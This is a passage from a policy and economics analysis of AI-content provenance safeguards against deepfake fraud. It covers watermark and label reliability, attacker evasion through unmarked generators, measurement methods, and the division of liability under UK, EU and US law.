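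Safeguards that depend on people often fail together because nobody becomes suspicious. Suppose the employee has three ways to check a request: a detection tool, a call to the director and a question to a colleague. The employee is suspicious in half of all cases. Each check exposes the fraud 60% of the time if the employee is suspicious and never otherwise. Each check therefore works 30% of the time on average, and the formula for independent routes gives a 66% chance of exposing the fraud. The true figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%. More checks of this kind cannot raise it above 50%.

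A fourth check at the same 60% would add only about 2 points. A bank rule that stops 20% of frauds whether or not the employee suspects anything would add almost 11. Dung and Mai recommend setting research priorities the same way, since a technique that fails more often can be worth more if it fails in different cases.

Different marks can also fail for the same reason. A fraudster who uses a generator that adds no marks avoids both the credential and the watermark. Posting an image to several platforms doesn't give independent chances of detecting it either. IPTC noted that in the March audit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed Meta AI's images because none of them read a particular metadata field.

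### When each party leaves the work to others

Step rates also change with the effort people make, and people may make less if they expect others to do the job, which economists call free riding. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways in which separate efforts can combine into something everyone shares. The efforts may add up, or the result may depend on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). People fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and by more under the best-shot rule.

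If the smallest effort determines the result, anyone who slacks damages it immediately and can't rely on others to make up for it, but if one good effort is enough, everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong experimental support for these predictions.

A labelling chain resembles the weakest-link case, but its parties have very different stakes. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that a weakest-link system can be unreliable under those conditions. In Varian's model, each party chooses a level of effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system works. Each party stops adding effort when another unit would cost it more than it expects to gain.

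As an invented example, suppose a working system is worth 2 to a social network and 20 to the engineering firm, each unit of effort costs 1, and the system works with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort that counts. Acting alone, the network would choose an effort of 0.7 and the firm 3.0. If efforts add up, the firm does all the work and the system works 95% of the time. If only the smallest effort counts, the firm gains nothing by exceeding the network's 0.7, and the system works at most 50% of the time. Maximizing their combined benefit minus costs in this second case would raise that to 91%. Varian finds that, in general, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system. When parties' costs differ, adding more parties tends to make the system less reliable.

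A real chain is slightly more forgiving, since raising any step's success rate raises the product a little, but the incentives are similar. A company's gain from performing its step is the value it places on the outcome multiplied by the success rates of everyone else's steps. If a reliable chain is worth 10 to a platform and reading the marks costs 3, reading them is worthwhile only if the other steps together succeed more than 30% of the time. That may be part of why content credentials have spread slowly. Platforms gain little from reading them while few files carry them, and generators gain little from adding them while few platforms read them. Getting one party to act can therefore make acting worthwhile for the next.

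Parallel routes have the opposite weakness. Only one needs to work, so each person may make less effort. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that assigning a second person to a task either could do alone can make the system less reliable. Suppose one payment approver catches 60% of frauds. If adding a second makes each relax until they catch only 35%, together they catch 58%, even if their mistakes are independent. The formula 1 − ∏(1 − *r*) is still correct here, but each *r* must be the rate a person achieves when they know about the other.

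### Attackers who choose the tool

All the rates so far are averages over everyone who posts. A fraudster who plans ahead can choose the generator, so protection against fraud of this kind depends on how reliably the worst available tool marks its output. If adequate watermarking spread from 38% of generators to 95%, ordinary users' pictures would become much easier to label, but a fraudster would only have to search a little longer for a generator without it.

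An average can hide this. For example, 1,000 AI-made pictures might include 950 from ordinary users and 50 from fraudsters. If the platform labels 60% of the ordinary pictures and 2% of the fraudulent ones, its overall labelling rate is 57%. But if the fraudulent pictures cause 90% of the harm, the rate weighted by harm is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 8%. If the platform then improves to 90% of the ordinary pictures but still labels 2% of the fraudulent ones, it could accurately report an overall rate of 86%, while the harm-weighted rate would be only about 11%.

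Real posts provide some evidence of such a gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform label or a visible notice in the picture on 58% of all the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts they identified. Among those found through words such as "war" and "flood", the share was 20% to 50%, depending on the platform. The researchers suggest that people who add an AI hashtag may be more willing to disclose and less inclined to strip the signals. Their sample doesn't separate fraudsters from careless users, so the labelling rate for deliberately deceptive posts is unknown and probably lower.

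Some attackers don't plan ahead and use whatever app is on their phone, and marks will catch a few of them. But that share is likely to shrink if labels start to cost fraudsters money, so past rates are a poor guide. Varian's model of an attacker helps to explain which safeguards keep working. If effort is easier for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter further attacks. If it is easier for the attacker, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make the maximum effort. Switching to an unmarked generator takes a fraudster almost no effort. Taking over the director's telephone number is much harder, and ringing that number takes the firm a few minutes.

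### False alarms and misplaced trust

A safeguard can also do harm, which has to come off the total:

net benefit = (harm without the safeguard × *P*) − cost of false alarms − harm from reduced care.

The benefit of a label depends on every step in the chain, including the weak steps of noticing and acting. Some of the harm from a wrong label arises much earlier. A photographer whose genuine picture carries an AI label will see the label and may lose work because of it, even if most viewers scroll past. A platform can therefore apply many more correct labels than wrong ones and still do less good than one would expect from that ratio. Attackers can also create false alarms on purpose, through the reversal attacks that Young and colleagues describe.

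*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) found that the true false-alarm rate can be substantially higher than advertised for virtually all existing watermarking schemes. One reason is that a provider picks one secret key and uses it on everything. In a hypothetical case, 95 keys in 100 wrongly flag 0.5% of human work and the other five wrongly flag 10.5%, for an average of 1%. A provider that picks one of those five will wrongly flag 10.5% of human work, and running the same detector again won't correct those errors.

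Reduced care is harder to detect and could easily have a larger effect. Suppose employees ring back on 60% of fraudulent requests, and the label chain independently catches 0.9%. If labels lead some employees to trust unlabelled clips, and the call-back rate falls to 59.6%, that cancels the labels' benefit. At 58%, the firm is clearly worse off than it would be without labels.

Nobody seems to have measured such a fall in call-backs, but people in experiments rely on labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels on AI-made pictures made people more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels slightly raised trust in unlabelled images. They argue that comparing this rise with the label's direct effect isn't enough, because even a small rise could do serious harm when it applies to every unlabelled fake on a large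 platform. That seems right, so the calculation should include the number of unlabelled fakes.

### How to measure a chain

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. A good programme would start with test files whose origin the researchers know (seeded content). These would come from many generators, including some that add no marks, and would be mixed with genuine photographs to reveal wrong labels. Before posting the files, the researchers would handle them in ordinary ways, such as saving them to a laptop, cropping them or taking screenshots. At each stage, they would record whether the mark is still there, whether the platform shows a label and whether viewers can see the label without clicking.

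Seeded tests would be better run from several accounts than from one. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded everything from a single account in a short period, which they acknowledge may have affected the results. Seeded tests also need a companion sample of real posts, even though identifying fakes among them is laborious and uncertain. In the Rijsbosch study, pairs of coders agreed only moderately to substantially on the main questions before discussing their disagreements.

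Measuring how reliably people notice and act requires trials with people. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) compares the usual designs. Surveys record what people say they would do. Mock platforms record what people click on, but participants know they are in an experiment. For payments, a firm could run a trial more like the hospital's phishing trial, with its management's consent. It would send staff harmless fake requests, randomly vary whether the linked clip has a label, and count how many reach the payment stage.

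A trial of the whole chain needs an enormous sample if the effect is as small as 0.9%. Suppose half the people in the control group would fall for the fake. The label would lower that share from 50% to about 49.5%, and a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 190,000 people in each group. Measuring the steps separately takes far fewer people. A trial of the whole chain is still useful for ruling out large effects, including harmful ones that nobody listed as a step. Such a trial would be far more practical for call-back rules, where the effect should be big enough to detect with a few hundred people.

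Researchers then need to repeat the tests. Indicator quotes Claire Wardle, a communications scholar at Cornell University, as saying that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working". Quarterly tests would catch changes such as YouTube's lapse on OpenAI's content, particularly if auditors replaced some files each time so that platforms couldn't tune their systems to the test.

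The last requirement is data on harm, and very little is public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. Only Instagram and X seemed to use its "synthetic media" tag. Instagram's entries show that it removed or demoted almost all the tagged content, but not how much it labelled. For fraud, the most useful records would show which attempts failed and why. Banks and employers hold those records. For example, the back office that stopped the New York wire presumably knows why it did so.

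### What a developer can count on

Developers may want to use these safeguards in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to release. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attempts a year to make fraudulent clips with its generator, and its refusals stop 700. It might cite a test in which platforms labeled 61% of marked and unmarked uploads, and conclude that only 117 clips remain a threat. But if the full chain succeeds only 0.9% of the time, about 297 remain, or all 300 if the fraudsters strip the marks.

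For deliberate misuse, a developer should give no credit to a step that an attacker can easily avoid. For ordinary users who mislead people by accident, some credit is reasonable, but it should be based on recent outside audits and the low end of the interval. On the March figures, the developer would have counted on Instagram for 9% rather than 14%. A developer should treat several safeguards as independent only if someone has looked for shared causes of failure.

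*Watermarking* (2026), which is about text, has a helpful format that lists the evidence a provider could give for each claim next to what that evidence does not establish. For example, a provider can report how much of its eligible output carries the mark and how often the detector finds it, but neither figure covers exempt or shortened text, or text from other companies' models. The paper also notes that a provider may have a better excuse for restricting access to its detector if the detector is unreliable, so improving it could leave the provider less free to restrict access. That incentive is a good reason to have outsiders measure the marking and detection rates.

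A developer can sometimes bring an outside step partly under its control. Google runs both Gemini and YouTube, and YouTube labelled the Gemini video in the September test. Other developers could agree with platforms on which marks the platforms will read, test the result every month and commit in advance to a response if labelling of their videos falls below an agreed level. For example, a developer could stop generating realistic clips of named people until the platform fixed the problem. Without such an arrangement, the safety case should still hold with the platform's step rate set to zero.

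## Who should take care, and who pays when a step is missed

How reliably people perform their steps depends partly on who loses money when they don't. If the accounts employee pays the fraudster's deposit, the engineering firm bears the whole loss, although the generator's maker and the social network also had a chance to prevent it. The law could shift some of that loss to them, giving them a reason to take more care.

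### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand formula

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. That usually means placing the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This party pays even if it did nothing wrong, because it is well placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accident and act accordingly.

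Courts more often ask whether someone was careless. The US judge Learned Hand expressed that test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. In that case, a tug's crew had mishandled a barge's mooring lines, and the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand first used the formula to judge a victim's care, making the barge's owner bear part of the loss for not keeping the attendant on board during working hours.

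By the same test, the engineering firm should ring its director. If one such request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the deposit is €100,000, the expected loss is €100 per request, while a call takes a few euros' worth of time.

### One loss that several parties could prevent

Suppose a fraudster posts a fake video of a famous investor, and a platform shows it to 100,000 users. If nobody takes care, 100 of them will lose €2,000 each, or €200,000 in total. The maker of the video generator could prevent this by reviewing every request for a video of a real person, for €120,000. The platform could catch the video with its own detection system for €60,000. Each user could also spend €1 worth of time checking the video before believing it.

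A user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €2,000, so the expected loss is €2 and skipping a €1 check is careless under the Hand formula. However, the platform can prevent the losses for €60,000, which is less than users would spend. Nobody knows in advance who the 100 victims will be, so all 100,000 users would have to check, at a total cost of €100,000. A court that compared the platform's €60,000 with one user's €1 could wrongly treat the user as the cheapest cost avoider. If each user also saw nine genuine videos that looked just as suspicious, checking all ten would cost users €1 million in total, five times the €200,000 that the victims would lose.

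The answer changes again if two parties' precautions work only in combination. Suppose the generator's maker could mark the video for €20,000 and the platform could read the mark for €30,000. Together, these steps would prevent the whole loss for €50,000. A court looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would miss this option. If the platform alone had to pay for the losses, it would buy the €60,000 detection system unless it could persuade the generator's maker to mark the video, perhaps by paying for the marking.

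Users could also wait to verify the offer until they are about to pay. Suppose 2,000 users, including the 100 victims, get that far, and a call to do so costs each of them €5.

| Who acts | Cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's maker reviews requests | €120,000 | €200,000 | €80,000 |
| All users check the video | €100,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Platform runs its own detection | €60,000 | €200,000 | €140,000 |
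| Generator's maker marks, platform reads | €50,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| All 2,000 users call before paying | €10,000 | €200,000 | €190,000 |
| Only 40% of them call | €4,000 | €80,000 | €76,000 |

Calling before payment is the best option if everyone does it and the worst if only 40% do. A bank could raise that share by holding the payment until the customer has called.

### When both sides can take care

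John Prather Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) and later work by Steven Shavell model accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help to prevent. If the injurer spends *x* on care, the victim spends *y*, and the probability of a loss *L* is *p*(*x*, *y*), the best combination minimises

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*.

Only victims have a reason to be careful if injurers never have to pay, and only injurers do if they always have to pay in full. A negligence rule can motivate both. Injurers take the required care to avoid paying, and victims take care because they then bear any remaining loss. Strict liability (liability without fault) can also motivate both if careless victims lose their claim. Victims then take care to protect their claim, and injurers take care because they have to compensate careful victims.

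These results assume that courts set the required care correctly, and the marking example shows how they could fail to. The platform can argue that checking for a mark would have prevented nothing because the file had none, and the generator's maker can argue that adding a mark would have prevented nothing because nobody would have read it. Both are right, so a court that judges each party by taking the other's behaviour as given would find neither negligent. The court would do better to ask what each party should have done if the other had taken the required care.

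Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) adds that a negligence rule does little to limit how much people engage in a risky activity. A video company that meets the required standard pays nothing for the frauds that still occur, whether its system makes a thousand videos or a billion. Strict liability would make the company pay for those losses, but victims would then have less reason to avoid risky situations.

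### Holding intermediaries responsible

The models assume that the injurer can pay. In fraud, the injurer is a criminal whom victims can rarely find, so the law may have to hold someone the criminal relies on liable instead. Reinier Kraakman analysed this approach in *Gatekeepers* (1986), where a gatekeeper is someone who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts.

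Kraakman sets four conditions for making gatekeepers liable:

- ordinary penalties don't deter enough of the wrongdoers
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in
- gatekeepers can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have
- the law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost

Banks meet the third condition fairly well, because a fraudster usually needs an account to receive the money. A social network meets it less well, because the fraudster can send the director's clip by email instead. The generator's maker hardly meets it as long as other generators add no marks. By this test, banks should bear most of the liability for payment fraud, even though they had no part in making or spreading the clip.

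### What cash-machine disputes suggest

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson compares how the United States and Britain handled disputes over cash-machine withdrawals that customers denied making. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without being able to inspect its systems. British banks became careless and eventually suffered an epidemic of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

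Customers who complained could even be prosecuted. John Munden, a British police officer, reported withdrawals that he said he had not made, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal two years later, after his building society had refused to let the defence's expert examine its computers.

A comparison of a few countries is weaker evidence than an experiment, because their banks differed in other ways. British banks that blamed customers may also have kept poor records of how much fraud there was. But the explanation is convincing because customers could do little beyond guarding their card and PIN, while a bank could find and fix faults in its own system.

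Who has to prove what is still unsettled. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the case of a Polish customer who had entered her login details on a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove that the customer was grossly negligent.

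### Britain's refund rule

In the Polish case, the thief made the payment, but in an authorised push payment (APP) fraud the victim makes it, as the accounts employee would. Many British banks used to refund such losses under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%.

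Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund scam victims who are individuals, very small businesses or charities. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half the cost. Before that, receiving banks generally paid nothing, although they held the accounts that fraudsters used. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full.

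Customers have to take some care too. Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists what a bank may expect of them:

- pay attention to warnings from the bank or the police
- report the fraud promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment
- answer reasonable requests for information
- agree to a police report

The bank can refuse a refund on these grounds only if it shows that the customer failed through gross negligence. It can't refuse if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024), a law firm's analysis, points out that only the first duty applies before the payment. A customer who never rang anyone to check, and whose bank gave no warning, could therefore still get a refund.

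### What has happened since October 2024

Frontier Economics estimates that APP fraud losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved somewhat anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. But the firms told Frontier Economics that the rule was a major reason for their stronger controls.

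UK Finance, the banks' trade body, instead counted a 19% rise in APP fraud in 2025. It counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figure includes older investment scams that victims were slow to discover. Frontier Economics counts frauds by the date they happened, which is the better way to judge a new rule, but its main estimate includes only those reported within six months, so the rule's effect on investment scams that take longer to discover is still unknown.

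Banks refunded 65% of all APP losses, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but that figure leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover, such as those for payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Before the rule took effect, many firms warned of moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that they were particularly worried about excusing all carelessness short of gross negligence. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful, and banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. The low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers were careful, since banks said the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Only 24% of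 consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could not have become less careful because of it. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey in which reimbursed victims said they felt more vigilant, but that doesn't show how people who have never been defrauded will behave once they know about the refunds.

Some fraud seems to have moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Banks also spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which reduces the £73 million to a net benefit of £17–29 million. If Frontier Economics also counts an assumed £18 million fall in frauds not yet reported, and attributes the whole £39 million rise in international fraud to the rule, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. It still thinks the rule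 is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it. That seems reasonable, but the evidence that refunds improve banks' behaviour is stronger than the evidence of a large overall saving.

The rule also leaves out the companies whose services fraudsters use to reach victims, and these companies pay none of the refunds. Some 69% of APP frauds start on online platforms, and they account for 30% of the money lost. Another 12% start with telephone calls and texts, and they account for 31%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* calls for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms and promises data on which platforms fraudsters use. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the refund rule for December 2026.

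### When EU platforms would have to pay banks

The EU plans to make platforms share some of the cost under a new Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced a political agreement on the regulation. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

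Under the text agreed by the Council of the EU (2026) and Parliament, banks would have to refund consumers tricked into paying by a fraudster who posed as their bank, using what looked like the bank's phone number, email address or other channel. The consumer would have to tell the bank and the police without undue delay. The bank could refuse only if it proved fraud or gross negligence.

Banks would have to tell platforms about fraudulent content that had led to payment fraud. If a platform knew about illegal content and did not remove it quickly, it would have to compensate the bank for refunds resulting from that content. Suppose thieves use a fake bank page on a social network to capture ten customers' passwords and steal €2,000 from each. The bank reports the page, the platform leaves it up, and ten more customers lose €2,000 each. The bank refunds all €40,000. It should be able to recover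 the second €20,000 from the platform, but probably not the first, because the platform did not yet know about the page.

This gives platforms a reason to act on reports but not to look for fraud themselves. The text expressly imposes no general duty to monitor. A platform that searches voluntarily may even find content it must then remove or pay for.

A platform is also liable only if the bank has to pay first. In the director's case, the bank would owe no refund under the impersonation rule, because the fraudster impersonated a company executive rather than a bank and the victim was a business. The bank would therefore have nothing to recover from the social network. Another provision, which isn't limited to consumers, might help the engineering firm more. Banks would have to monitor payments for signs of fraud, and the payer's bank would have to refund the payer unless it could show that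 both it and the receiving bank had done so. This wouldn't help the firm if the banks had monitored the payment and missed the fraud.

The regulation would also weaken the protection in the Polish case. A bank could delay refunding an unauthorised payment for up to 15 business days if it had objective reasons to suspect the customer of gross negligence. The bank would still have to prove the negligence, but the customer would be without the money in the meantime.

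### Suing over a stripped mark or a missing label

If no refund scheme applies, the victim can try to sue for negligence. The engineering firm would have to show that the generator's maker or the social network owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by failing in that duty. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to find such a duty between strangers when the loss is purely financial.

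The obvious wrongdoer is the person who deliberately strips the mark, but that is usually the fraudster. A platform that removes the mark while converting the file has a better defence. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose software stripped copyright information from their pictures. They lost because they could not show, as US copyright law required, that the company knew or had reason to know that this would encourage or conceal infringement. The case didn't involve AI marks, but it shows how hard it can be to hold a company liable for losing metadata in routine processing.

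Causation is an even bigger obstacle. The firm normally has to show that it would more likely than not have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken care. Suppose the network carelessly left the label off. On the rough figures used earlier, 11% of viewers notice a label on an AI-made image and 25% of those act on it, so a label would have saved the firm in only about 3% of cases. That is far below "more likely than not", so the claim fails even if the network was plainly at fault. In general, suing someone for skipping a step becomes harder as the later steps become less reliable.

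Courts could instead make the network pay in proportion to the lost chance. For a €100,000 loss, it would owe about €2,750. Over many victims, these payments would roughly equal the losses that labels would have prevented, which in theory gives the network the right incentive. But courts accept this approach only in limited settings, such as medical negligence in some US states, and few firms would sue for €2,750. Some provenance laws provide for a fine for each missing mark or label, which avoids the problem because the regulator need not prove that anyone lost money.

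### When the target did not check

A call to the director probably would have prevented the loss, so the employee's failure to ring was probably a cause of it. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share of the blame. If the court put 80% of the blame for a €100,000 loss on the firm and 20% on the platform, the firm could recover €20,000. In many US states the firm would recover nothing, because those states bar claims by victims who were mostly at fault.

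In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer had agreed to buy 20 vehicles from another for about $736,000. A hacker got into the seller's email account and sent false payment instructions, and the buyer wired the money without ringing to confirm them. A US appeals court sent the case back for trial to establish whose failure to take reasonable care had contributed more to the loss. That question is close to Calabresi's, but it covers only the two victims. The companies that ran the email and payment systems weren't part of the dispute.

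### US platform immunity

An American court might never decide what a platform should have done, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted offensive advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran received many threatening calls. He told the company, but more advertisements appeared. The court held that the company was immune even after he had told it. Under the EU's payment rules, by contrast, a platform could be liable for failing to act on a report.

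A claim that the social network should have labelled the director's clip would probably be barred by the same immunity, since it concerns how the network presented someone else's video. A claim over a broken promise can avoid that immunity. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a court allowed a woman to sue over an employee's alleged promise to have fake profiles removed, which her former boyfriend had posted with nude pictures of her. A platform that promised a particular person that it would label or remove a clip might also be liable, but a general policy statement is less likely to be enough.

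The generator's maker has a weaker claim to immunity, because its own system helped create the video. The firm suing it would still have to prove duty, fault and causation.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

Product liability doesn't require proof of fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI systems. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume either one if, for example, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

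The directive would not help the engineering firm, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so a woman who develops a diagnosed illness after someone makes an intimate deepfake of her might claim that the generator was defective because it lacked adequate safeguards. A breach of the EU's new ban on such systems could support her case. She couldn't bring the claim over the picture itself, because the directive doesn't treat the content of media files as a product.

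The directive sensibly prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the victim by pointing out that a third party also contributed to the damage, though the victim's own fault can reduce the amount. The generator's maker therefore couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the platform that failed to remove the picture.

She would still have to find out which generator made the picture. She could learn this from a watermark, even if nobody had read it in time to prevent the harm. But providers then have a reason not to mark their output, because an unmarked picture is harder to trace to them. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so she may have no one to sue except the person who made the picture.

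### How much care to expect from targets

The best argument for leaving some duties with targets is that they have information nobody else has. The engineering firm, unlike a social network, knows whether it is buying a foreign supplier, and it can easily ring its director to check. If a bank or platform always covered the loss, the firm might stop checking. The British results don't settle whether this would happen, since they mostly concern individuals who had never heard of the refund rule. A company that employs lawyers and writes its own payment procedures would be much more likely to notice that it no longer bore the risk. Some insurers address this by covering payment fraud only if the employee rang to verify the request.

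Potential victims differ greatly in what they can do to protect themselves. A large company can require a second approval for every new account, but a frightened grandparent can't. If the law requires the same care from both, many losses will fall on people who could not realistically have prevented them. Britain's exception for vulnerable customers reduces this problem, though it depends on the bank recognising who is vulnerable.

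Targets also can't control systems that other parties run. The employee can't make a social network preserve a credential, and can't read a watermark whose detector is private. Making the firm pay when those steps fail won't improve them, just as blaming British customers didn't fix the cash machines.

It therefore seems right to expect large companies to make a call-back before an unusual payment, and to let them bear much of the loss if they skip it. Consumers should lose a refund only for ignoring a clear, specific warning, because banks can more easily spot unusual payments and spread the cost of the frauds they miss. Targets should have no duty where the only precaution is unreasonable. A woman could make intimate deepfakes less likely by removing every photograph of her face from the internet, but millions of women would have to do the same, and the harm to their work and social lives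 would count as part of the burden in the Hand formula.

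## How provenance laws divide the duties

The provenance laws of the EU, California, India and China specify in advance who must take which steps, whereas a court considers a missed step only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued. All four require AI companies to mark their output. They differ most over whether platforms have to do anything with the mark.

| Step | EU | California | India | China |
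|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the file | Providers | Providers; camera makers from 2028 | Online services that offer AI tools | Providers |
| Preserve the mark | Nobody has to; platforms are only encouraged to | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Online services that offer AI tools | Everyone; malicious removal is illegal |
| Detect the mark or the AI content | Providers must supply a detector | Providers must supply a tool; large platforms must look for standard marks from January 2027 | Large social media platforms must check what users declare | Platforms must check the metadata |
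| Display a label | Professional deployers | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Services that offer AI tools; large social media platforms | Providers, users who post, and platforms |
| Remove content | Not in the AI Act; other laws apply | Not in these laws | Platforms, within three hours of an official order | Not in the labelling rules; other laws apply |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new one | Possible loss of immunity for users' content | Set by other laws |

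### Marking and labelling under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect the marks. Deployers must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

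The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without a tool. A video can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive, as with a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The engineering firm would therefore have to label even an honest AI clip of its director. The fraudster probably has the same duty, since regular income from fraud would make the activity professional, but a labelling rule won't deter someone already committing fraud.

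People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), written when the guidelines were still a draft, said that individuals might have to label deepfakes they published on matters of public interest. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity as exempt. Someone who posts a deepfake of a bombing for attention needn't label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts must. The page that posted the fake Haifa video was eligible for payments from Meta, so its duty would have depended on whether it actually earned anything.

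Article 50 also requires that people get the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For a deployer's label, that is when they see or hear the content. For the provider's hidden mark, the guidelines interpret this as the moment when somebody who wants to verify the content opens a detection tool. The provider has therefore complied even if an accounts employee never becomes suspicious enough to check.

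Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". The criticism is fair if we consider only the marking duty, though the deployer's label is supposed to inform everyone who doesn't run a check. But this label is missing when the deployer is dishonest or exempt, which is when viewers most need another warning.

### Why most EU platforms can ignore the mark

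A social network that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI system that made it. The guidelines "strongly" encourage these platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the AI Act sets no penalty for refusing. The social network can therefore convert the director's clip, discard its credential and show no label.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce risks to society, including the effects of disinformation on elections. One measure the DSA lists is marking deepfakes prominently, whatever tool was used to make them. A platform can argue that it reduces the risk in another way. But DSA fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, so the European Commission could put real pressure on a platform if it decided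 that labels were necessary.

The draft guidelines might have given viewers more power. According to the law firm Covington (2026), they suggested that a deepfake could be illegal content under the DSA simply because its deployer had not labelled it. Anyone could then have reported it, and the platform would have had to deal with the report. The final guidelines' passages on the DSA don't repeat this suggestion. It would have filled a gap, but platforms would have had to determine whether each uploader was a professional or a private person, and they often can't.

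Deployers who want to comply also depend on platforms. They may use a platform's own labelling tool, but they remain responsible for the result, and a label that people can only find by going through layers of menus isn't clear enough. An advertising agency could declare its use of AI and still break the law because Instagram put the label in the post's description.

### The EU's code and the end of the grace period

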